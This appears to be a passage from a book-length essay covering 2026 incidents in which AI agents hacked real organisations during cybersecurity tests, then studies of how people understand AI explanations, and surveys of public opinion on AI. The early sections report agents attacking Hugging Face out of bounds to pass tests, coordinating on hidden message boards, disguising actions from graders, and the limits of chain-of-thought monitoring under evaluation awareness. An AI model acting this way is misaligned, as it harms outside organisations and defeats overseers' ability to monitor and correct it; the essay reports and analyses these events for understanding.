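After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. Anthropic describes the cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest dated from April, according to McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports the company's explanation that a misunderstanding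 with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

After a fourth incident came to light, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. A person reading one a minute around the clock would need more than 17 years to finish them. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

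Finding the four known cases is a reasonable check on the method, because a search that missed half of all incidents would find all four only one time in sixteen. But that calculation assumes the incidents are unrelated, and all four happened in tests built by the same partner. A search could be very good at finding incidents like these and still miss other kinds, especially those that left no sign of internet access for the first scan to flag.

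No outsider could have run this search. A company has all its transcripts, knows what went into training, and can rerun the model or examine its activations. METR had to ask for each set of records and couldn't look through OpenAI's systems for others. But an outsider can decide that evidence isn't good enough when the company might have accepted it. METR told OpenAI it was willing to publish with the incomplete set of transcripts as long as it clearly disclosed that the set was incomplete. METR received the fuller set only after showing how much was missing.

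An outside account can also be checked against other people's records. Hugging Face reported cutting off the attackers on 13 July, which matches METR's transcripts. Anthropic's conclusion that there were no further serious cases can't be checked this way because nobody else has the 481 million transcripts.

METR's independence had limits. OpenAI chose the dates and could remove any non-public information, apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where noted in its report. It also admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its drafting and editing decisions. OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026), and METR had not seen it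 beforehand.

In a LessWrong comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a reader argues that an investigation on these terms "cannot be called an independent report in any sense". The reader wants something closer to the access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. The criticism of the terms seems fair, because OpenAI could have refused the second and third visits and left METR with 285 transcripts. But it seems too harsh on the findings, several of which embarrassed OpenAI.

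### Why written reasoning is a weakening source

All these investigations depend on the chain of thought. It is in something close to English, it covers most of what an agent does, and investigators can search it by computer for a word like "ethical". The method is reliable only to the extent that what a model writes matches what causes it to act.

In the Hugging Face case, there is some reason to trust the match. The agents worked hard to make their recorded actions look innocent, but METR found no sign that they tried to disguise their reasoning, even though a grader could have read that too. METR isn't sure why. One possibility is that OpenAI tries not to reward or punish models for what they write in their chains of thought, so the agents may never have learned to write them with a reader in mind. If so, the evidence was good partly because of a training policy, which a company could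 change.

Even an accurate chain of thought leaves out some of a model's reasoning. Most people can work out 7 × 8 in their heads but need paper for 347 × 862, so their written work would show a teacher only how they solved the second problem. As people get better at arithmetic, they solve more problems in their heads, and AI models similarly seem to be doing more of their reasoning outside the chain of thought. Anthropic's interpretability team gave this as a reason for its new priorities. At some point, a decision to break a rule may be simple enough for a model to make without writing it down, and investigators would then need tools that read activations.

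The agents' writing can also become hard to follow. METR marked some passages of their reasoning as too unclear to paraphrase with confidence, and does not know what "binding the forge" means in one message, though most of the material was readable. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report for the UK AI Security Institute that draws on 25 expert interviews, examines how AI systems may become harder to investigate after an incident, as well as to audit beforehand and monitor in use.

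Another problem is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. In December 2026 the Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If testers ran 500 scenarios with a model like this, it would raise the possibility of a test in all but 20. Even if it behaved perfectly in those 20, its true rate of misbehaviour when it doesn't suspect a test could be as high as 14%, because a model with that rate would get through 20 scenarios without misbehaving about one time in twenty. The model might also suspect a test in some of those 20 without writing it down.

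The incidents of 2026 suggest that a model can behave worse when it thinks it is being tested, although people usually worry that it will behave better. In the four Anthropic cases, the company had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. A model that believed this would have had no reason to think its targets were real, so its attacks are weak evidence of what it would do to a company it knew was real. OpenAI's agents knew that they were in a test and that Hugging Face was outside it. Their motive was to get a passing grade on the test.

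### Why a group is harder to understand than one agent

When METR's investigators first read the messages, they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit, they learned that it was an agent's name and usually referred to one of the most important organisers on the board. They could see this only once they had nearly all the transcripts and could trace each message to the agent that wrote it.

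An investigator can find most of what influenced a single agent by reading its transcript, but when there are 1,200 agents, the reason for one agent's action may be in another's transcript. METR picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that originally came from this one organiser, often through other agents. The agents didn't always know how they had influenced each other. The one that started the main board apparently believed that the others had all discovered messaging at the same time, when in fact they had found its messages and copied it.

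One of the same LessWrong commenters worries that people monitoring agents won't find any single transcript that makes coordination obvious. Each transcript might look harmless, showing an agent that reads a file, checks a password and reports the result, while the group as a whole is breaking into a company.

Agents on the board also developed rules that let them put work on hold, veto a plan or claim ownership of a task, and some took these rules seriously. One asked the board for permission to email a real researcher from a hacked account. Another agent, which had itself found the stolen Hugging Face login details, vetoed this as social engineering, and the first complied. A different agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan, received none and went ahead. As with the three-member board that refused to release a model, the outcome depended on the procedure as well as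 on what each member thought.

*Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026) studied a related problem in agents that were supposed to cooperate. Teams of agents acted less safely than single agents on software and consulting tasks, though each agent had been trained to behave well. Much of the gap came from *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because others could deal with it. In 1968, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané found that people who overheard a stranger having a seizure were slower to get help if they thought others could hear it too. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Letting them chat or criticise each other's work didn't reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did.

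This might explain why almost no agent on the board thought of alerting a human, and why "peers doing it" could count as a reason to continue. But METR had no lone agents to compare them with, and the few agents that did consider reporting gave other reasons for not doing so, such as that it wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it. The study explains this particular group less well than it supports the general claim that a group can behave worse than its members. It also gives investigators a reason to do more than test the model by itself, since a model that behaves well alone may not do so among a thousand copies.

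### Were these just security failures?

Some critics think the attention to the agents' reasoning is a mistake. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender (2026), in *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, argue that the hacking incidents were fundamentally failures of ordinary security. In their view, talk of "rogue models" makes the products sound powerful and shifts the blame from companies to their software. McKerchar, who works for the security company Sophos, also sees the OpenAI case as mainly a matter of containment, to which thirty years of security practice still apply.

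METR's own timeline gives them a lot of support. OpenAI has said its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. On 26 June, an agent gained administrator access to the system they shared. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage there, and OpenAI paused some tests, investigated and wiped the system. It approved a restart on 7 July, and by the next evening agents had set up two new message boards. For these tests, OpenAI had also deliberately switched off filters that METR thinks would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack. People at OpenAI made all these decisions, and they also decided to give thousands of agents a set of tasks, many of which were impossible.

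But poor security explains only how the agents could reach Hugging Face, not why hundreds of them attacked it after recognising that it was out of bounds. If a dog gets through a broken fence and bites someone, the owner should have mended the fence, especially if the dog had escaped before. The owner also needs to know why the dog bites, because otherwise it may bite a visitor who comes in through the gate. Asking why doesn't excuse the owner, who is responsible for the dog. Similarly, OpenAI is responsible for how it trained its models as well as for where it let them run.

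The security reading fits Anthropic's cases well, because a misconfigured test environment and a false statement about the internet explain most of what is publicly known about them. It fits the Hugging Face case less well. Better isolation might have prevented the attack, but the model would still have treated an impossible task as a reason to go beyond its instructions. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, also look for a position between those of the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. They cite other cases that became public in the weeks before they wrote, such as OpenAI agents that used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions.

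The critics have a stronger case about what investigators choose to study. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigations that focus on the model's behaviour rather than management's decisions risk building the company's defence for it. Six of METR's seven questions were about the agents. The other, which OpenAI had asked METR to add, was about whether ExploitGym contributed to what the agents did. METR could therefore report what individual agents were thinking on the evening of 8 July, but not who at OpenAI had approved the restart the day before or what those people knew about the risks.

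## Experiments on whether people understand AI when it is explained to them

METR's investigators were specialists who could ask OpenAI for more records when something was missing. Most people who get an explanation of an AI system are more like the bank's loan applicant, who receives a paragraph or two and has to interpret it. Even a perfectly faithful explanation may not help such a reader, so some researchers run experiments to test whether people understand the explanations they are given.

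Researchers usually test understanding with a task rather than by asking people whether they understand, because people tend to overrate their own understanding. Participants see a system's output with some kind of explanation, then do something that requires understanding, such as predicting what the system will do with a new case or noticing when it has made a mistake. Other participants do the same task with a different explanation or none, and the researchers compare the groups. Predicting what a system will do and catching its mistakes are different skills. For example, a driver may know that the satnav always picks the motorway and still not notice that the motorway is shut today.

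### People who could see the whole model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested both skills before chatbots were common. Over four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the selling prices of flats with help from a simple model that multiplied a few facts about each flat by fixed numbers and added up the results. For some people the model used two facts, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and for others it used eight. Some could see the fixed numbers, and others saw only the model's predictions. The two models gave the same rounded price for all but one of the test flats, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the models.

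In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten flats in New York and then saw twelve new ones. For each new flat, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. A comparison group had no model. People who could see the workings of the two-fact model were the best at guessing its predictions. They also reported trusting it slightly more than people given the hidden eight-fact model trusted theirs, but they followed it no more closely. Following it more closely on ordinary flats would have improved their estimates, because the model was more accurate than they were on those flats.

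The last two flats had more bathrooms than bedrooms. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom, however many bedrooms there were. The researchers had invented one of these flats, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the models priced it $700,000 higher than the same flat with one bathroom. People who saw the $350,000 figure could have used it to spot the problem, but they corrected the price less than people who didn't see it. The other flat was real, and people did better on it without a model.

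The likely reason is that the workings drew attention away from the flat. In a later experiment, people gave their own estimates before they knew there would be a model, and those who then saw the workings corrected its mistakes better than people had in the earlier experiments. In another, some people got a note pointing out that a flat was unusual, and there was then almost no difference between those who could see the workings and those who couldn't. An unplanned analysis also fits this account. People who could see all eight numbers were worse at predicting the model than every other group, including those who could see none.

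The result on errors held up with 750 new people and lower prices, but it rests mostly on a single unusual flat. The participants were also online workers paid a fixed fee, so they had little reason to study the numbers. Still, this was about the easiest case possible, because the model's complete workings fitted on one screen. If people miss errors there, a partial explanation of a model with billions of weights probably won't be enough for them to catch errors. Telling them that a case is unusual might help more.

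### Longer explanations and higher confidence

People who use a chatbot rarely see its workings and usually have only the explanation it writes. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 301 people in the United States could judge answers from such explanations. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all old models by 2026. Each person saw 40 exam or trivia questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

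To measure how well participants told right answers from wrong ones, the researchers calculated how often participants would give a higher estimate to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. Participants scored about 59–60%, while the models' internal probabilities, which participants couldn't see, scored 75–78%. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, and most of it was missing from the prose.

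People also thought the answers were more accurate than they were. The choice of questions may explain some of this. The researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, and the models got only 50–63% of the final set right. Someone with a fair idea of how a model usually performs would therefore overestimate its accuracy on these questions. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling the right answers from the wrong ones.

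In a second experiment, with 179 of the participants, the researchers varied the explanations. Each began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and gave long reasons (typically 64 to 115 words), short reasons or none. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with no reasons, and the data favoured the hypothesis of no real difference.

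The strong effect of wording about certainty suggests that a chatbot would be easier to judge if it admitted doubt at the right moments. The researchers went back through the responses and kept only those where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, such as "I am not sure" when the probability was low. In these cases, people's confidence was a much better guide to whether the answer was right.

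Matching the wording to the model's confidence may not lead people to better answers, however. It did not improve participants' choices on the exam questions, where they also chose an answer themselves. They went along with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those same questions were right 39% of the time. Someone who knows that an answer is doubtful but has no other source can at most leave the question unanswered, and the experiment didn't give participants that option.

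### From one answer to the next

People also have to decide which jobs to give an AI system, usually after seeing it do something else. Judging a human this way works fairly well, since someone who can do calculus can almost certainly add up a restaurant bill. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make the same kind of inference about language models.

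Participants estimated the chance that a model would answer a certain question correctly. They then saw whether a model had got a *different* question right, and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the result on one didn't change anyone's estimate for the other, so the researchers focused on pairs where it did. A wrong answer generally changed people's estimates more often than a right one.

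Some people revised their expectations of a model in ways that were reasonable but wrong. Llama-2 correctly worked out a quantity in economics, then failed at plain arithmetic. It also kept track of three footballers swapping positions, then failed a nearly identical question. In both cases, people who saw the model succeed had become more confident that it would answer the second question correctly.

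As a result, a better model can do worse in practice. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while a better one can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user who tries the first model soon learns to give it only arithmetic, and it answers 100 out of 100 questions correctly. The same user tries a few arithmetic questions on the second model, decides that it's good at mathematics, and gives it 100 questions of each of the three kinds. It answers 200 out of 300 correctly.

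Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models. They trained another language model on the survey to imitate people's judgements, then scored how well these simulated expectations matched what each of the eight models could do. They also varied the penalty for expecting success where a model failed. When wrongly expecting success counted the same as wrongly expecting failure, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569 out of 1. When it counted 99 times as much, as it might for medical advice, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and a much smaller model called Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392. Because that gap is tiny and the expectations were simulated, the ranking is less convincing than the individual examples of misplaced confidence.

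These failures are also dated, because a leading model of 2026 would not fail at the arithmetic that Llama-2 got wrong. People's habit of expecting someone who can do a hard task to do an easier one has probably changed less. This habit could mislead users of newer models less often, because a model that rarely fails will usually succeed as they expect. But those users also get less practice at noticing failures, and may give the model more important work. Results from GPT-4 and Llama-2 can't show which effect is larger.

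### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

The participants in these experiments were mostly lay people, and nobody tried to teach them anything that people didn't already know. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a more ambitious study, which tried to teach four of the best chess players in the world ideas that human players lacked. The researchers looked for these ideas inside AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy, and became stronger than any person. The study is a rare direct test of whether people can learn a model's unfamiliar concepts from examples.

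The researchers found the concepts in several steps:

1. They collected positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Such positions probably involve something the program learned late in its training.
2. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations. For each position, the researchers took the continuation it favoured and several that it rated as worse.
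3. They looked for a direction in the program's activations that might explain the preference. Its score, a dot product like those for chess, rain and tax, had to be at least as high along the favoured continuation as along the worse ones: *v*·*z*⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻ at each step, where *v* is the direction and each *z* is a list of activations. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.) Among the directions that passed, they took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which leaves most of the entries at zero.
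4. They tested whether each concept could be taught to another program. The pupil was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the right move in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. It had to improve on new positions after training on examples of the concept, and the researchers compared this with training on random positions. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
5. They dropped another 27.1% of what was left because activations from top-level human games could describe those concepts about as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games could.

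Fewer than 2% of the candidate concepts were kept, and these had no names. In the published version of the study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) warn that the concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying. They describe one as, roughly, manoeuvres that move pieces all the way across the board.

The researchers therefore taught the concepts without words. The pupils were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's moves and calculations. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The 2023 report gives percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

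| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

All four improved, and together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The fourth player's improvement was a single puzzle.

In one of the puzzles, the natural move is to bring a bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero instead moves the bishop further up the board, where Black can chase it away with a pawn, and then retreats it to that central square. The extra bishop move seems wasted, but it provokes a pawn move that weakens Black's king. Several moves later, this weakness makes it worthwhile for White to give up the queen. The grandmaster played the natural move, and missed AlphaZero's plan in all four puzzles for this concept before the lesson. After the lesson,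 the grandmaster found the plan in two of four new puzzles.

The teaching failed for another concept, which involved accepting a loss of material in return for space on the board. Before the lesson, one grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle, but not all of the plan behind it. After the lesson, the same player rejected AlphaZero's pawn move in another puzzle because Black could reply with a rook move that seemed to keep the extra material. In AlphaZero's calculations, the rook was badly placed there, and White kept pushing the pawn.

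### How much did the grandmasters understand?

The scores are weak evidence by themselves. The puzzles before and after the lesson were different, and one set may have been easier. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, although the researchers had made this comparison for the computer program they taught. A player who learned only that the answer tends to be a slow, strange-looking move might have improved without learning any particular concept.

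However, the scores may understate what the players learned. After the lesson, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one, which counted as wrong. Their comments also suggest that they partly understood the reasons for AlphaZero's moves. The player in the bishop puzzle explained that the pawn's new position would give White something to attack.

Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), a summary of a magazine extract from a book by Grace Huckins, similarly reports that the players seemed to have some explicit understanding, but that it was difficult to tell how complete it was. This is partly because nobody has put the concepts into words that could be compared with what the players say. Better evidence would be a player using an idea in a tournament months later, teaching it to somebody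 else, or being able to say in which positions it stops working.

### Being sure without understanding

In *The Legibility Problem*, Carter, a computational biologist, points out that chess players study the evaluations of chess programs and trust them even when the moves make no sense to anyone. This trust is reasonable because the programs win. Carter also mentions metformin, a diabetes drug that doctors have prescribed for decades without fully knowing how it works. In both cases, people can test whether something works without understanding how.

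Mathematics has the strictest test of this kind. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that checks that each step of a proof written in a formal language follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If it accepts the proof, the theorem is true, even if an AI system wrote the proof and nobody has read it. People don't need to understand why the theorem is true, but they still need to understand what it states, because the program can't check whether the formal statement means what they think it means.

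A case from November 2026 shows the difference between verifying a proof and understanding it. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture concerns yes-or-no questions about a large set of data. It implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer such questions with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, a research system from the start-up Physical Superintelligence found a proof on the third day of a run. The proof was certified by Lean, a program that checks proofs, and this was enough to make the result certain. Scott Aaronson, one of the conjecture's two namesakes, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts had also gone through the proof and understood it. This gave them things the certificate couldn't, such as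 a sense of which steps matter and where else the method might apply.

Very little of what AI systems do has a checker like this. A checker needs an exact statement of what counts as correct, and people disagree about how to turn "This model treats applicants fairly" into one. "Changing the postcode never changes the decision" is exact, and if the bank's model used only five yes-or-no answers and a short list of postcodes, an auditor could test it by trying every combination. If applicants also write a letter, there are too many possible letters to try, and nobody has a general way to prove such a claim about a large model. Even a proof might not show that the model is fair, because the model could use something else in the letter, such as the name of a school, to much the same effect as the postcode.

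In science, experiments can test a prediction but can't prove a theory. Mario Krenn, a researcher at the University of Tübingen who works on AI for physics, expects that computers will fairly soon produce solutions in the field that physicists can't understand. Newsroom America reports that Krenn calls this the "dystopia of future science" and finds it unacceptable, because the purpose of physics is to understand things from first principles. An engineer who needs only a better battery might not mind. Krenn thinks new tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into pieces people can manage.

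Been Kim, a researcher on the chess study, hopes to teach people at least some of what scientific models learn. According to the magazine extract, science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. Physics students learn from exercises, but somebody who understands the theory has to write them. AlphaZero's puzzles didn't need such a person, because the program could supply the answers and its playing strength was a reason to trust them. The grandmasters also didn't have to explain the ideas to anyone, whereas scientists would probably be unhappy with a method they couldn't explain to their colleagues.

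### Experts, lay users and practice

The grandmasters had a lifetime of chess experience, and the researchers chose them partly because AlphaZero's ideas might be just within their reach. Their success is only weak evidence about whether an ordinary club player could learn the same ideas. It is also weak evidence about whether AI experts would have an advantage, since the grandmasters were experts in chess rather than in the program. Knowledge of the subject may be more useful than knowledge of the program for catching mistakes. A doctor can reject a wrong dose without knowing anything about the model that suggested it, while most of the people in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments had no independent knowledge to check the answers against. Those who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were no better at judging the answers, though their ratings don't establish that they were experts.

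The experiments with lay people are best read as evidence about people's first encounters with AI models. A typical participant finished Vafa and colleagues' survey in 12 minutes and gave each revised estimate after seeing a single answer from a model. The researchers expect that people's judgements may change as they get to know these systems.

Someone who uses the same assistant every day for a year will see thousands of answers and should learn something from them. How much they learn probably depends on whether they discover the assistant's mistakes. A programmer finds out within seconds that code doesn't run, but someone who asks for the date of a treaty may never discover that the answer was wrong, and will count it as a success. Some of what users learn will also go out of date when the company replaces the model. To measure the effect of practice, researchers could follow the same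 users for several months, plant known errors in a few answers, and compare how many the users catch at the beginning and at the end.

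## What surveys show about public knowledge and opinion of AI

People who use AI every day tend to feel that they understand it, but they don't seem to know much more about it than anyone else. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports an online survey of 5,154 American adults, conducted between 5 July and 1 August 2026. Of the daily users, 82% said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of the whole sample. When asked whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate, daily users got 49% right on average and the whole sample got 48%, both slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing if "don't know" wasn't an option.

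A survey can measure what people say they know about AI, what they get right on a test, or what they want done about it. People who say they know a lot don't necessarily do well on a test, and people can strongly want regulation while having very little technical knowledge.

### What people say they know and what they get right

Americans report knowing more about AI than they did a few years ago. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, conducted from 17 to 23 February, in which 48% said they had heard or read "a lot" about AI, up from 26% in December 2022. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 70% call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024.

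Tests give a less flattering picture. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling group Tavern Research asked 2,301 adults what a chatbot does when someone asks it a question. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analysed the data:

| What the chatbot is doing | Chosen by |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing which words should come next, from patterns it learned (counted as correct) | 28% |
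| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer written by a person in the background | 6% |

Random guessing would have put each answer at about 25%, so the 45% who chose the database answer suggests a shared misconception. Regular users did no better, with 27% correct. Only 51% of respondents knew that chatbots make things up, and people who had never used one were slightly more likely to know this than users were (52% to 49%).

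For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They asked whether language models work by prediction, by following predefined rules or by replicating how the human brain works, and rewarded correct answers. Only 24% chose the correct answer, prediction, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

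The answer keys are a bit crude, however. Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so "looking it up" is sometimes partly right. "Guessing the next word" also leaves a lot out, as Anthropic's researchers showed when they changed a model's answer by replacing "spider" with "ant" in its internal computation. A person could get these questions wrong and still have a usable idea of what chatbots are good for. But someone who thinks every answer comes from a database will probably trust invented answers too much.

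### Does knowing more change what people want?

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a Bryson Gillette survey for the Future of Life Institute, compared people's knowledge of AI with their preferences for its development. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The pollsters interviewed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, asked them to judge what AI could already do, and scored their answers out of 16. Among those who scored 12 or more, 79% thought the potential extinction of humanity was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored 7 or less. High scorers also supported regulation more strongly.

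Self-rated knowledge showed the opposite pattern. Among people who rated their knowledge as advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development, compared with 39% of those with low test scores.

The test isn't neutral enough to show that knowing about AI makes people cautious, or that merely thinking they know about it makes them reckless. To get full marks, people had to say that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down. Both answers are defensible, but someone who fears AI for any reason is more likely to give them. People who clicked through the survey without reading would also have scored low and given lukewarm opinions, which would produce part of the same pattern.

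Experts are a better comparison because they clearly know more about AI. In April 2025, Pew published a comparison of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts found through AI conferences. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. But when asked whether they worried more that the government would go too far or not far enough in regulating AI, 56% of experts and 58% of the public said not far enough. This suggests that ignorance is not the main reason people want regulation.

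The experts may be more optimistic partly because they know more about AI, but people who expect a technology to do harm are also less likely to make a career of it. Pew asked the public a similar question in February 2026, and 16% expected a positive effect on society. That survey had no new sample of experts, so it can't show whether the gap between experts and the public has narrowed.

### Answers without opinions

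Some people answer survey questions without having an opinion. *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) compared the answers that the same Americans gave to the same political questions in interviews in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, the answers changed so much that many people seemed to be answering almost at random. Converse later called such answers non-attitudes, according to the biographical entry *Philip Converse*.

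A majority can hold steady from one poll to the next even when many of the answers are non-attitudes. Suppose 40 people out of 100 firmly want more regulation of AI, and the other 60 have no opinion and answer by tossing a coin. The first poll finds about 70% in favour (40 + 30). A second poll of the same people also finds about 70%, so opinion looks solid from the totals, though about 30 people have changed their answer.

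The obvious test is to ask the same people twice and compare their answers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes 1,241 Americans who answered in February–March and again in June–July. A correlation of 0 means that people's first answers don't help predict their second, and 1 means that they predict them perfectly. In the coin example the correlation would be about 0.29. For expected effects of AI on the country, it was 0.64, almost as high as the 0.66 for people's reports of how often they had used AI in the past month. So most people were not answering at random about AI's effects, though it is much easier to give consistent answers over four months than over Converse's two years. The 0.64 figure also covers only 1,089 people, apparently because the analysts left out anyone who answered "not sure".

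There is no such correlation for the most relevant question, whether the government has done too little to regulate AI. The share who thought so rose from 65% to 68%, and the average person's answer moved by about the same amount. Neither number would reveal people who answered at random, because their changes in opposite directions cancel out.

People can give unstable answers even when they have an opinion. The political scientist Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague questions could produce much of the instability Converse had found. The question "Should there be more regulation of AI?" is vague. When Pew asked what kind of AI first came to mind, 29% of people mentioned chatbots and 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. Someone who thinks of chatbots in one survey and science-fiction robots in the next may give two different answers without having changed their mind about either.

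### How solid are the majorities for regulation, a pause or a ban?

A second test is to change the wording, which changes some results considerably. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. Of these, 9% were more excited than concerned, 52% were more concerned than excited, and 37% felt both equally. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) describes a survey by the AI governance non-profit Fathom in which 40% were excited, 23% concerned and 35% both. The samples may also differ, since nearly two-thirds of Fathom's respondents used AI at least weekly, while about half of Pew's never used chatbots. Either way, neither survey alone establishes the level of public concern.

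Answers about the pace of AI are more consistent. In Pew's February survey, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and only 2% too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% said "too fast" in an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. YouGov (2026) found 71% in May. The lowest recent figure is in *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), which reports that half of voters thought AI was moving too fast.

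Support for regulation also persists when the question is worded quite differently. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% want more regulation and 12% want less. When the Rutgers survey offered a choice between strict regulation because of the risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation, people preferred strict regulation by 59% to 25%. Random answers would push these results towards an even split, so non-attitudes alone can't easily explain margins this wide.

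Pausing AI development has somewhat weaker support. In April 2023, YouGov tested three wordings of a question about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 58% with no arguments given, 61% with an argument in favour, and 60% with arguments on both sides. In another poll that year, which added a neutral option, support was lower at 51%, with 25% opposed. In the Bryson Gillette survey, just under two-thirds of respondents supported an immediate pause until AI is proved safe, but they had first read long descriptions of what advanced AI might do.

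In the same survey, 30% of respondents thought superhuman AI should never be developed, and a larger group wanted to allow it only once someone had shown it could be controlled. Together, the two groups form a majority against building superhuman AI under present conditions, but only a minority supported a permanent ban when they could choose something milder.

That survey also shows that people who rate proposals one at a time can support conflicting ones. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, and at least as many supported "heavily regulated development". Those shares add up to more than 100%, so some people must have supported both.

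The third test is to offer "not sure" as an answer. When Pew did so, 16% chose it on the question about pace. Of the 127 people who had heard or read nothing at all about AI, half were unsure how it would affect society over the next 20 years, but the other half made a prediction. The margin of error for so small a group is 10 points, but this is about as close as a survey gets to direct evidence of non-attitudes. These answers have little effect on the national figures because the group is only 3% of adults.

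The share of unsure answers also suggests that people have thought more about whether to regulate AI than about how. In the Annenberg survey, 1% were unsure whether the government had regulated AI too little or too much, but 33% were unsure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. The gap is so wide that the first question probably didn't openly offer "not sure" as an answer. Support also weakens when regulation involves a trade-off. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet people were split on slowing down if that meant falling behind other countries.

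The evidence indicates that far more people want more control over AI than don't, but this doesn't show that they support any particular law.

### Party

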